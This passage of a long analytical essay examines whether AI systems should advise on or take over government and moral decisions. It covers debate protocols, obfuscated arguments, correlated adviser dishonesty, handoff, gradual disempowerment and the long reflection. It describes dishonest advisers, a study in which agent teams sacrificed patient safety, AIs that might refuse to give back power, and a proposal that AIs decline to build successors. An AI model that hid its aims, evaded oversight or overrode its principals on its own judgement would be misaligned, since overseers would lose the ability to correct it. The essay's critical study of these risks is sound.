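Researchers can still measure what influences the judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions and found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This would favour sincere advisers, but a sincere system may be mistaken, and if most models have learned similar moral views from similar texts, debates between them would tend to confirm those views. Carro and colleagues also cite evidence that when debaters take turns, judges favour whoever speaks second. Researchers can see that this bias lowers accuracy on factual questions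 and correct for it, but on moral questions they can only swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.

Debate can still improve moral decisions that depend partly on facts. Ruth may be wrong about the care home's staffing or about how quickly her father's condition will get worse, and a rival system could point out the mistake. In the choice between policies A and B, two systems could argue about whether A cuts the risk of catastrophe to 6%. They could also show ministers the best case for each weight that might be given to later generations, though ministers shouldn't assume that the winning system has found the right one.

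### Checking an argument step by step

If an argument is too long for anyone to follow as a whole, people can still check parts of it. Suppose the case for policy A has 100 steps and one is false. An official who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If a rival system identifies the false step, the official has to check only that one.

A dishonest adviser could, however, build an argument in which every step looks fine and even an equally intelligent rival can't find the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The rival can only say that something must be wrong, and a dishonest rival could say the same about a good argument.

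Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in 2025 that is meant to reduce this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong, and the two debate that claim in the same way until they reach something a person can judge. If the estimator thinks each of 100 independent claims is 99% likely to be true, it should give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100), even though it can't find a flaw in any single claim.

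The case for this method is mostly theoretical so far. The method also works only if people can judge the last steps. An argument about Ruth's father might end in a staffing record, but it might also end in the claim that a promise to a parent outweighs a risk of injury. Breaking that claim into smaller pieces might clarify the disagreement without resolving it.

### Asking advisers that were trained separately

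A government could also put the same question to several advisers from different developers. How much this helps depends on whether they would go wrong for the same reasons. In the earlier example, a 10% doubt about the honesty of an almost infallible adviser left officials only 9% confident in its advice to let an epidemic kill a million people. Now suppose other advisers of the same quality agree:

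| Advisers that recommend the option | How much of the 10% doubt they share | Officials' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 9% |
| 2 | None | 50% |
| 2 | Half | 16% |
| 2 | All | 9% |
| 3 | None | 91% |

"Half" means that there is a 5% chance that a common cause has made both advisers dishonest, and that the rest of the doubt about each is independent. Even that much overlap removes most of the benefit of a second opinion, and the overlap may be large because developers train on similar texts with similar methods. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one adviser recommends the option and another rejects it, at least one is wrong or lying, and officials know which question to investigate.

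Letting advisers confer can also spread mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and gave each judge a different persona, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion tended to correct mistakes in the mixed panels and spread them in the uniform ones. In a separate test with three copies of one model, requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These panels judged factual questions rather than giving advice, but governments would still be wise to collect each adviser's answer before letting any of them see the others'.

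### Why critique among colleagues may not help

A single "adviser" may in practice be a team of AI agents that divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having such agents check one another didn't reliably work. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to decide how many sick patients to miss.

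Teams of one manager and eight coders generally sacrificed more safety than the same model working alone. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with a team than with the model alone. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap for the same model was 3 points, so results on one task didn't predict those on the other.

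The researchers tried having coders review each other's work, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task.

The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. A reviewer who approves one module has done what was asked, even if the modules together are dangerous. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was sending sick patients home, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap less clearly on the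 recommender.

The same could happen with advice on policy A. One agent might forecast the treaty's chances, another work out the cost and a third write the summary. Each part could pass review even if the final recommendation failed to mention the hospitals the government would have to close. In debate, by contrast, the critic's job is to defeat the whole answer.

The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any other agent's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This combination also did best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. But every agent was a Claude model already trained to behave well. If the agents were less trustworthy, giving one the power to overrule all the others might itself be dangerous.

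### What developers tell their models to do

Outsiders can test an adviser more easily if its developer has published how it is supposed to behave. Anthropic has done this for its Claude models in a constitution that explains how Claude should act and why. The January 2026 version sets a higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves, and rules out even white lies. Claude should volunteer information that a user would probably want, and should express no more confidence than it has. It may try to change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses. If it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

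Under the constitution, Claude should also protect users' independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make society's opinions more alike. It should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own opinions and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Some reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't turn every request into a lesson. Ruth might be happy to rely on Claude for the rules on care-home fees, but not for the decision about her father.

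OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, which means that, within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of it. A 2025 version included a rule that models should never pursue their own agenda by steering users.

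Faithfulness and human agency can conflict when somebody asks for advice. If Ruth says "just tell me what to do", giving her an answer would be faithful to her request, but helping her to think first may better respect her agency. A good adviser could do both by giving its view along with the consideration that would most easily change that view.

OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover. That is reasonable, but it may make the document harder to use as a test. Outsiders can check whether a model follows a specific rule, such as never telling a white lie, but they may disagree about whether it showed care.

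Published standards make some measurement possible. Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude's constitution to choose eight ethical dimensions on which to score the consulting proposals, and found that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the model alone. But another Claude model did the scoring, and it may have shared some of their blind spots.

### Does the training carry over?

A model can follow its developer's rules in the situations it was trained on and break them elsewhere. This matters for long-term policy because a government would ask about situations nobody has faced before.

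In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but its behaviour in separate audits didn't. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may therefore carry over to new situations better than training on examples of it. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach its models why its principles matter.

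More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training can carry over, because Lindsey was describing what often happens. The sepsis experiment is an example of poor generalization, since the models changed their behaviour when they merely joined a team of copies of themselves.

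The result about training directly on the test may be the most useful of these results for a government choosing an adviser. If officials publish their test questions, a developer can raise its model's score, perhaps unintentionally, without making the model more honest in general. Officials would learn more by keeping the questions secret and varying the setting. They could present the same choice between policies A and B in a minister's private chat, in a long technical report and as a task for a team of agents, then check whether the adviser mentions the hospitals each time.

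## Should AI make the decisions instead of advising on them?

If an AI adviser had passed every test, a government would soon find it hard to justify spending time checking its advice. Suppose a minister works ten hours a day and receives 300 recommendations daily from a system that is right 99% of the time. She has two minutes for each. If she spends an hour on one, she usually finds that the adviser was right, and 30 others have to wait. Colleagues who approve everything unread get more done and probably make no more mistakes. She may well eventually do the same, and the AI will then be making the decisions even though nobody voted to let it.

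*Types of Handoff to AIs* compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but the way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour is to study the vizier's mind rather than the king's.

Courts have kept weaker systems in an advisory role. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, but could not let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks this arrangement works when the gap in ability is modest, because judges can still form their own view. (Later research found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers.) But a judge who overruled a superintelligence would need some reason to think she knew better.

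### The case for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should want AIs to make most high-stakes decisions eventually, for three reasons:

- **Virtue.** Evolution didn't aim to make people good, whereas developers can aim to make AIs good. The essay rates today's models as already nicer and more reflective than people, and suspects that a more coherent Claude would decide better than most presidents.
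- **Competence.** Some future decisions will be very hard, such as how to divide up resources in space without wasting them on competition.
- **Speed.** If technology advances very quickly, some dangers may require a response faster than any human can give.

One argument for letting AI make the decisions is that better advice wouldn't be enough, because people ignore moral advice they don't like. If a superintelligence told them that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, most of them probably wouldn't do much about it.

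The essay also guesses how much value different futures would hold. In the table, the best possible future scores 100.

| Future | When to expect it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the correct values guide everything | Successful handoff, if moral realism is true | 100 |
| Compromise: a fair deal between reasonable moral views guides everything | Successful handoff, if it is false | Below 10 |
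| Unguided: nobody steers by any particular values | No handoff | Below 1 |

A lot depends on these guesses. Suppose moral realism is true and a handoff today would have a 5% chance of producing the optimal future, and would otherwise produce one worth nothing. Its expected value would be 5 out of 100, more than five times what people could expect if they kept control forever, so a 95% risk of losing everything would be worth taking. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend taking such a risk, and wants strong evidence of alignment first. That caution makes sense if people can wait, because preparation that raised the chance from 5% to 50% would be worth far more than an early start. But someone who doubts that an unguided future would be so much worse, perhaps because they care mainly about people alive today, has much less reason to hand off at all. A misaligned AI might also create a future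 worse than nothing.

### What the AIs would have to show first

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from studying their internal workings or from good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths and sometimes hold moral views that people don't. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better than the best humans.
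- No lock-in: they are willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before they take over most of them.
- Testing: they have already made lower-stakes decisions well, for example by running a company. There should also be a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

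Current models fail at least the coherence condition, judging by the erratic rankings of moral violations that Wasson and colleagues found.

Some of the conditions are also in tension with each other. A philosophically able AI should sometimes reach moral conclusions that surprise people, but an AI with bad goals might do so too. And if the AI keeps revising its values, as it is supposed to, it may act on different values ten years after people test it. People would have to trust the way it changes its mind, which is harder to test than its current opinions. Running a company well wouldn't show that the AI can be trusted either, because a selectively dishonest AI would also do that.

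Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, would give even unaligned AIs legal standing and some control of the future, as people do with their children. He expects such AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, because they learn from human data. But an AI can understand a moral concept without caring about it, and superintelligent AIs, unlike children, would start out far more capable than the people giving them control.

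### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Even an AI that met all six conditions might have no right to govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "I know what should be done" to "I should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks the justification must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, a standard that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies this to the idea of giving economists extra votes. Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and he thinks that is enough to defeat the proposal.

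Estlund thinks results matter. Tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way to choose laws, but nobody would accept it. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. He argues that democracy does better than chance and is acceptable to people who disagree about who the experts are. On this view, a superintelligence could be far more accurate than any parliament and still lack authority.

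This standard may be too demanding, since some reasonable people also object to democracy. Estlund himself allows in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. For an AI, the obvious answer would be that citizens had voted for it. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) that a "super-persuader" could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of their own.

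Bentham's Bulldog replies that taking part in politics may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Nobody thinks voters should choose which cancer treatments to develop, and few people object that children can't vote. People also already hand power to elected representatives. Landa and Pevnick (2019) give the comparison with representatives some support. Estlund argues that majority rule, unlike rule by experts, doesn't permanently subject some people to others, but Landa and Pevnick point out that a defence of direct democracy doesn't automatically cover representative democracy. Still, voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up, whereas a full handoff to AI would permanently leave adults without a say.

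Bentham's Bulldog also replies that most future minds may be digital, and if they have interests of their own, keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise billions of them for every human who keeps a vote. He therefore suggests giving digital minds political rights, after which they would come to make nearly all decisions. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that in a country with 50 million voters, somebody could copy one digital citizen 60 million times and win every election. The country would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people buy power by paying for copies. Each original could instead share a single vote with its copies. That would remove the incentive to copy, but digital minds then wouldn't outvote humans merely by multiplying, so this wouldn't hand decisions over to them.

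Rost examines a more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited domain, people can override it, and they must regularly renew its mandate. Rost finds that even a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do its job would fail four of six tests of good government for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping its mandate narrow and ensuring society can cope if it breaks down. It would be harder to fix the other two, which are that citizens couldn't follow its reasons and would live at the mercy of something much more capable than they are, however kindly it treated them.

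People could try to judge the system by its results, as they judge central banks. Even when a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and replace the leadership. Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would all fail, because each relies on overseers who can evaluate the system's work for themselves. The overseers would need some measure of good results, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether that measure captured what people cared about. This is a serious problem for any defence of handoff based on results. The problem is less serious where success is obvious, such as whether an epidemic has ended, and Rost notes that having several superintelligences check one another might change this conclusion.

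### Losing influence without deciding to

People might lose control even if they never agree to hand decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI plotting against them. States and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies could do the same, and its automated police wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Companies and countries that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that didn't.

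People would probably notice some of this, but fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state supports everyone whose job AI has taken, citizens will depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because limits cost money and countries without them would gain an advantage.

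In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the trend could branch or reverse, perhaps after serious conflict. He is probably right that the drift isn't inevitable. But resistance works best while the economy and the army still need people, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it gets harder every year after that.

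Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a good handoff might look a lot like gradual disempowerment, except that power would pass to morally scrupulous AIs instead of short-sighted profit-maximisers. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks some kind of handoff is probably inevitable in the long run, so people can only choose which kind. It is unclear why competition would favour the scrupulous AIs. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people will sometimes face a definite choice, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system, and can insist on the conditions then. That may be true of the legal system, but the minister who gets 300 recommendations a day never faced a definite choice about handing over control.

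### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A handoff to the wrong AI might be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that it isn't obvious why leaving power with people, who may later pass it to AI, is safer than giving it to AI, which may later pass it back. One reason to think it is safer is that people who keep power can still hand it over later, but they couldn't take it back from a superintelligence that wanted to keep it. The essay proposes a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which people could reclaim control, and training that makes AIs worry about lock-in.

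Such a process works only if the AI accepts limits it could overcome. Rost compares this to the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took emergency powers in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But a Roman dictator had a six-month limit, and other Romans could punish him for overstaying. People might have no way to punish a superintelligence, so its restraint would depend on its values or on technical limits that nobody yet knows how to build.

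People could instead keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, which would only make him play worse. The comparison assumes Carlsen is on the beginner's side. Suppose 1% of an AI's proposals are malicious, and human reviewers would block half of these but also 20% of the good ones. The veto is then worth having if a malicious proposal does more than about 40 times as much harm as a good one does good, since 0.5 × 1% × 40 is roughly 20% × 99%. A veto could easily be worth having for decisions about the constitution or the armed forces, though not for bus timetables.

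Some emergencies may leave no time for a veto, which is the point of the argument from speed. But Bostrom and colleagues note that governments can slow events until human decisions can keep up, instead of deciding faster.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* would have AIs handle the urgent risks from powerful AI while people kept control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth. Bentham's Bulldog has nearly the opposite priorities in the essay, and most wants AIs to make the big moral decisions that people would get wrong. Under Redwood's approach, mistakes about values could still be corrected, but AIs managing an emergency would make many choices that shape the long run anyway.

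### Letting people keep what is nearby

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which people control the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The AIs would give up almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are reachable, so people could keep the whole Milky Way, with its few hundred billion stars, and still leave the AIs more than 99.9999% of the reachable stars.

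The same paper gives a more general reason to favor such deals. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, it matters most that whoever holds power cares at least a little about other people. Bostrom and colleagues call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

But people would need some assurance that the AIs would respect the border once they controlled everything beyond it. The AIs would give up little by keeping to the compromise, but that doesn't guarantee they would, so the compromise still relies on alignment. It also does nothing for people who object to what happens in distant galaxies, and it fits poorly with the argument from speed. Decisions about distant galaxies can wait a very long time, while those that can't wait for human deliberation, such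 as how to respond to a new weapon, are mostly about Earth, where people would still be in charge.

### Who controls the adviser?

An AI that makes decisions, or whose advice everyone follows, gives enormous power to whoever sets its goals. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways power could become concentrated. The first company or country to build superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Owners of capital could collect the income that now goes to workers. A regime with automated surveillance and security could stay in power without support from the public or even most of the elite.

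They don't defend one political ideal. Instead they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift anyone's priorities, whatever those are now, and arrive at twelve "desiderata", or desirable features of policy, in four groups:

- Efficiency: reasonably quick progress, effective safety techniques, little chaos, and a way to stabilise the world if countries would otherwise fail catastrophically to cooperate.
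- Allocation: a share of the benefits for everyone, room for many values that are cheap to satisfy, and no unnecessary upheaval in who holds wealth and power.
- Population: no mistreatment of digital minds, and coordinated decisions about creating new ones.
- Process: wisdom and technical understanding, rules that can adapt, and either fast decisions or the ability to slow events down.

Everyone bears the risk, including people who have never heard of AI, so everyone should benefit. Most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none, which is a reason to spread power widely. But the paper doesn't resolve a conflict within the list. Stabilising the world might require a single agency with control over every country, and that agency would be an exceptionally tempting target for anyone who wanted its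 AI to serve them alone.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests two safeguards. An international project could build the AIs that will have the most influence, or governments could require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before acting on it, with investigators checking for collusion. Requiring agreement would help protect against one company's hidden instructions, but would be less effective against mistakes that all the companies share. A government that controlled every company in its territory could also bypass the requirement.

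If AI made the decisions, someone would still have to choose its values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether experts or the public should do this. They think the most promising argument for the public is that experts who set an AI's values may be illegitimately coercing its users, but this argument first requires showing that alignment can coerce people at all. That is difficult to show for an AI adviser whose users can ignore it or switch to another, and much easier for an AI that decides who gets a hospital bed.

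An AI could also try to work out what the public wants and then do it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, oppose making the results of such methods binding. They argue that a people has no single, existing will to measure, so every method involves choices about whose views count as representative. If the results were binding, whoever designed the method could present their own choices as the will of the people. Revel and Pénigaud would instead use the results as a guide to help citizens think.

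### Would the public accept it?

There is little direct evidence about whether people would accept government by AI, but psychologists have studied AI in moral roles within companies. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments. In one, people read about a shoe company that had put either an AI or an executive in charge of making sure its factories followed ethical rules. They were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when the AI was in charge (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In a similar experiment about a bank, participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives.

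People were less keen on letting AI make rules than on letting it enforce them. The researchers asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale where 100 meant a complete preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules and 34.5 for making the rules, so people leaned towards the human in both cases. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that people refused an AI's help more often when it would act for them than when it would only advise them.

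Public acceptance of AI decision-makers might also be fragile. When Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that the AI in charge of the shoe factories had previously put profit before ethics, willingness to buy fell from 4.85 to 3.49, a drop about four times as large as the AI's advantage over a human. People seem to like AI in these roles largely because they assume it has nothing to gain, but they could be wrong if its owner has something to gain.

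## Should humanity settle its moral questions before building superintelligence?

Before a government can follow an AI's advice or hand decisions over to it, somebody has to choose the AI, using whatever moral judgement people have at the time. People could build superintelligence early and have its help while they work out the answers to their moral questions. Or they could make the world safe first, think for as long as they need, and only then take steps that nobody can undo, which would give them longer to correct a mistake before it becomes permanent.

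### The long reflection

Philosophers call the period of thinking in the second plan the long reflection. In Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), it is the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its long-term potential is low and stays low. It then works out what it wants, and finally sets about achieving it. The requirement that the risk stay low is demanding because, as *What is existential security* points out, even a small, steady risk makes a catastrophe nearly certain eventually. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

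*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill explains the purpose of such a reflection. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, but he defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and that they should find them before spreading to other stars. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in another interview he suggested a million years. He thinks the delay would sacrifice little, since Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion years. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

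During this time people would postpone decisions that could fix the course of the future, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology. They would avoid committing to one moral theory, or even one method of doing ethics. MacAskill would have them pursue what looks good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, empathy and cooperation. They wouldn't have to settle everything. Ord asks only that they be confident enough in the "broad shape" of their aims before each irreversible step, and MacAskill allows that they might end with a compromise.

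MacAskill's reflecting society already has vastly more intelligence than ours, and may have obedient AIs running its economy. But it doesn't tell them to "figure out what's right and then do that", which he calls reckless even though he is sympathetic to moral realism. So he would postpone letting AI choose society's values, but not necessarily building superintelligence. That works if people can keep control of a superintelligence for thousands of years. If they can't, building one is itself irreversible, so it should be postponed too.

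### Could anyone forbid irreversible change?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that irreversible change can come from many small choices as well as from a few dramatic decisions. For example, nobody decided that American cities should depend on cars, but after decades of people buying cars and moving to suburbs, undoing it would cost an enormous amount. To prevent this kind of change for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than one that only guarded against nuclear war and pandemics. Hanson thinks it should be called a "world government". Ord hopes to avoid world government, and wants only the minimum binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody.

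Hanson also doubts that such an authority would ever give up power. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), asks why people who could run a joint philosophy project for 10,000 years would want to stop. Both critics also doubt that the phases can happen in the order Ord proposes. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* summarises the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would probably take large, irreversible decisions about things like global governance, which people were supposed to leave until they had finished thinking.

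One reply is that the reflection could forbid only changes that are impossible to reverse and permit those that are just hard to reverse, like car-dependent cities. But with unlimited resources, hardly anything short of extinction is impossible to reverse, so this rule would forbid almost nothing. A workable version would probably ban a short list of things, such as sending colonists to other stars. Enforcing such a ban would take much less power than freezing society, though values could still drift in ways nobody chose.

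The worry that the reflection would never end is harder to answer. For most of human history, people lived in societies that barely changed from one century to the next. This suggests that a static world is bearable, but also that people could get used to one. An endless reflection would be better than extinction but might still waste most of the future's potential. To guard against this, the ban could lapse every 50 years unless a large majority renewed it. A small group then couldn't prolong it, but a somewhat larger minority could end it too early.

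### Dai's case for pausing

Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, favours a pause because he thinks people are bad at philosophy and are about to need a lot of it. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he lists the ways he knows of for AI to lead to a good long-term future:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
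- They solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people take thousands or millions of years to think.
- AIs obey their users, enough of whom care about philosophy to get it right eventually, and nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

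Dai finds it hard to see any of these working without something going wrong. A commenter on the essay asks whether people need to solve so much, since they might need a lot of philosophy for the best possible future but much less for a pretty good one. Dai agrees that this could be true but doesn't want to rely on it.

Dai's argument for pausing soon depends on which fields AI speeds up first. In forum comments, he argues that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because these fields offer little of the data or quick feedback that developers use to train it. Without a pause, people may get AIs that excel at science, coding and manipulating people before they get any that can help them decide what to do with those abilities. AI might even slow philosophy down if it gets better at making bad ideas sound convincing than at finding good ones.

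AI might instead speed up philosophy more than technology. Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophy needs no experiments, so AI could do it quickly, whereas a new drug has to go through trials however clever its inventor is. Dai has also noted this possibility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of the 2019 essay that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there than in technology. Dai replies that developers will spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it.

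Today's models' scores on moral reasoning are only weakly linked to their scores in mathematics and coding, which fits Dai's view slightly better. Carlsmith, who expects the philosophical ability to come by default, adds that it might matter whether it comes early. If dangerous technologies arrive two years before the philosophical ability to handle them, that ability may come too late to help.

Tom Davidson, who also writes about the transition to advanced AI, would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thinks a pause might be ten times more useful once AI can help with the problems people are pausing to solve. If that figure is right, it is better to wait as long as the later pause is more than a tenth as likely to happen as the earlier one. Dai asks why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and build the machinery for a later one, and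 people could use it to make AI better at philosophy. If it ended only once they had aligned AIs that were good at philosophy and strategy, further pauses would be easier to arrange. But if governments have the will for only one short pause, an early one could rule out a later one.

How long a pause needs to be depends partly on how many problems people have to solve. Suppose the chance of solving any one problem is 50% with no pause, and each extra decade halves the chance of failure. A good future might require solving just one such problem, or four separate ones:

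| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The first decade of delay helps most if there is only one problem to solve, but with four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, and the third still adds a lot. People who think a short pause would capture most of the benefit may therefore be assuming that there are few problems, or that some of them don't need to be solved.

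### Would people do better by themselves?

More time helps only if people use it well. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he was much less sure. People may not want to reflect, and believers may avoid arguments that could weaken their faith. Others may start from bad intuitions, or accept an argument but fail to act on it, as many do with the case for vegetarianism. He says the result could be anything from large parts of humanity agreeing to all 8 billion people ending up with different views.

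He now aims for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people are on track to reach a near-best future even if they don't yet know what that future looks like. He wants power spread widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and hear too little disagreement to correct them. He puts more hope in groups with different values striking deals than in everyone agreeing. Such a society could still postpone its biggest decisions, but it wouldn't need everyone to agree before making them.

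Dai is more pessimistic about people than MacAskill. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that the name "long reflection" wrongly suggests that people only lack time. Dai thinks they also don't know how philosophy works, overrate their own competence at it, treat morality partly as a contest for status, and are easy to manipulate with plausible arguments. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that over thousands of years, the ideas that win might be those that spread best. These problems would affect people even if they reflected for a million years without AI.

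This weakens the case for unaided reflection, though Dai still wants a pause. He hopes that people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and could continue if nobody gains the power to stop them permanently. Some of the flaws may also be useful. A society might get less done if nobody cared about status, and might have trouble holding together if everybody questioned every institution. Dai therefore wants to preserve a process that nobody, himself included, understands well, and it is hard to know which changes would damage it.

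### Advice on strategy if nobody pauses

People may not get a pause at all. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), a forum post also by Dai, proposes that researchers make AI better at high-level strategy. A strategically competent AI might realise that it shouldn't help build a more powerful successor, because it isn't good enough at alignment or philosophy to do so safely. It could then help people arrange a pause. Dai prefers this to an AI that just refuses to work, because the developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away.

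In his comments, Dai goes further, arguing that without a pause, AI's skill at strategy may matter more than its skill at philosophy. Someone with a billion dollars could ask it how to spend the money and which questions they should be asking. Strategy lacks feedback just as philosophy does, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and developers already train AI on smaller strategic tasks.

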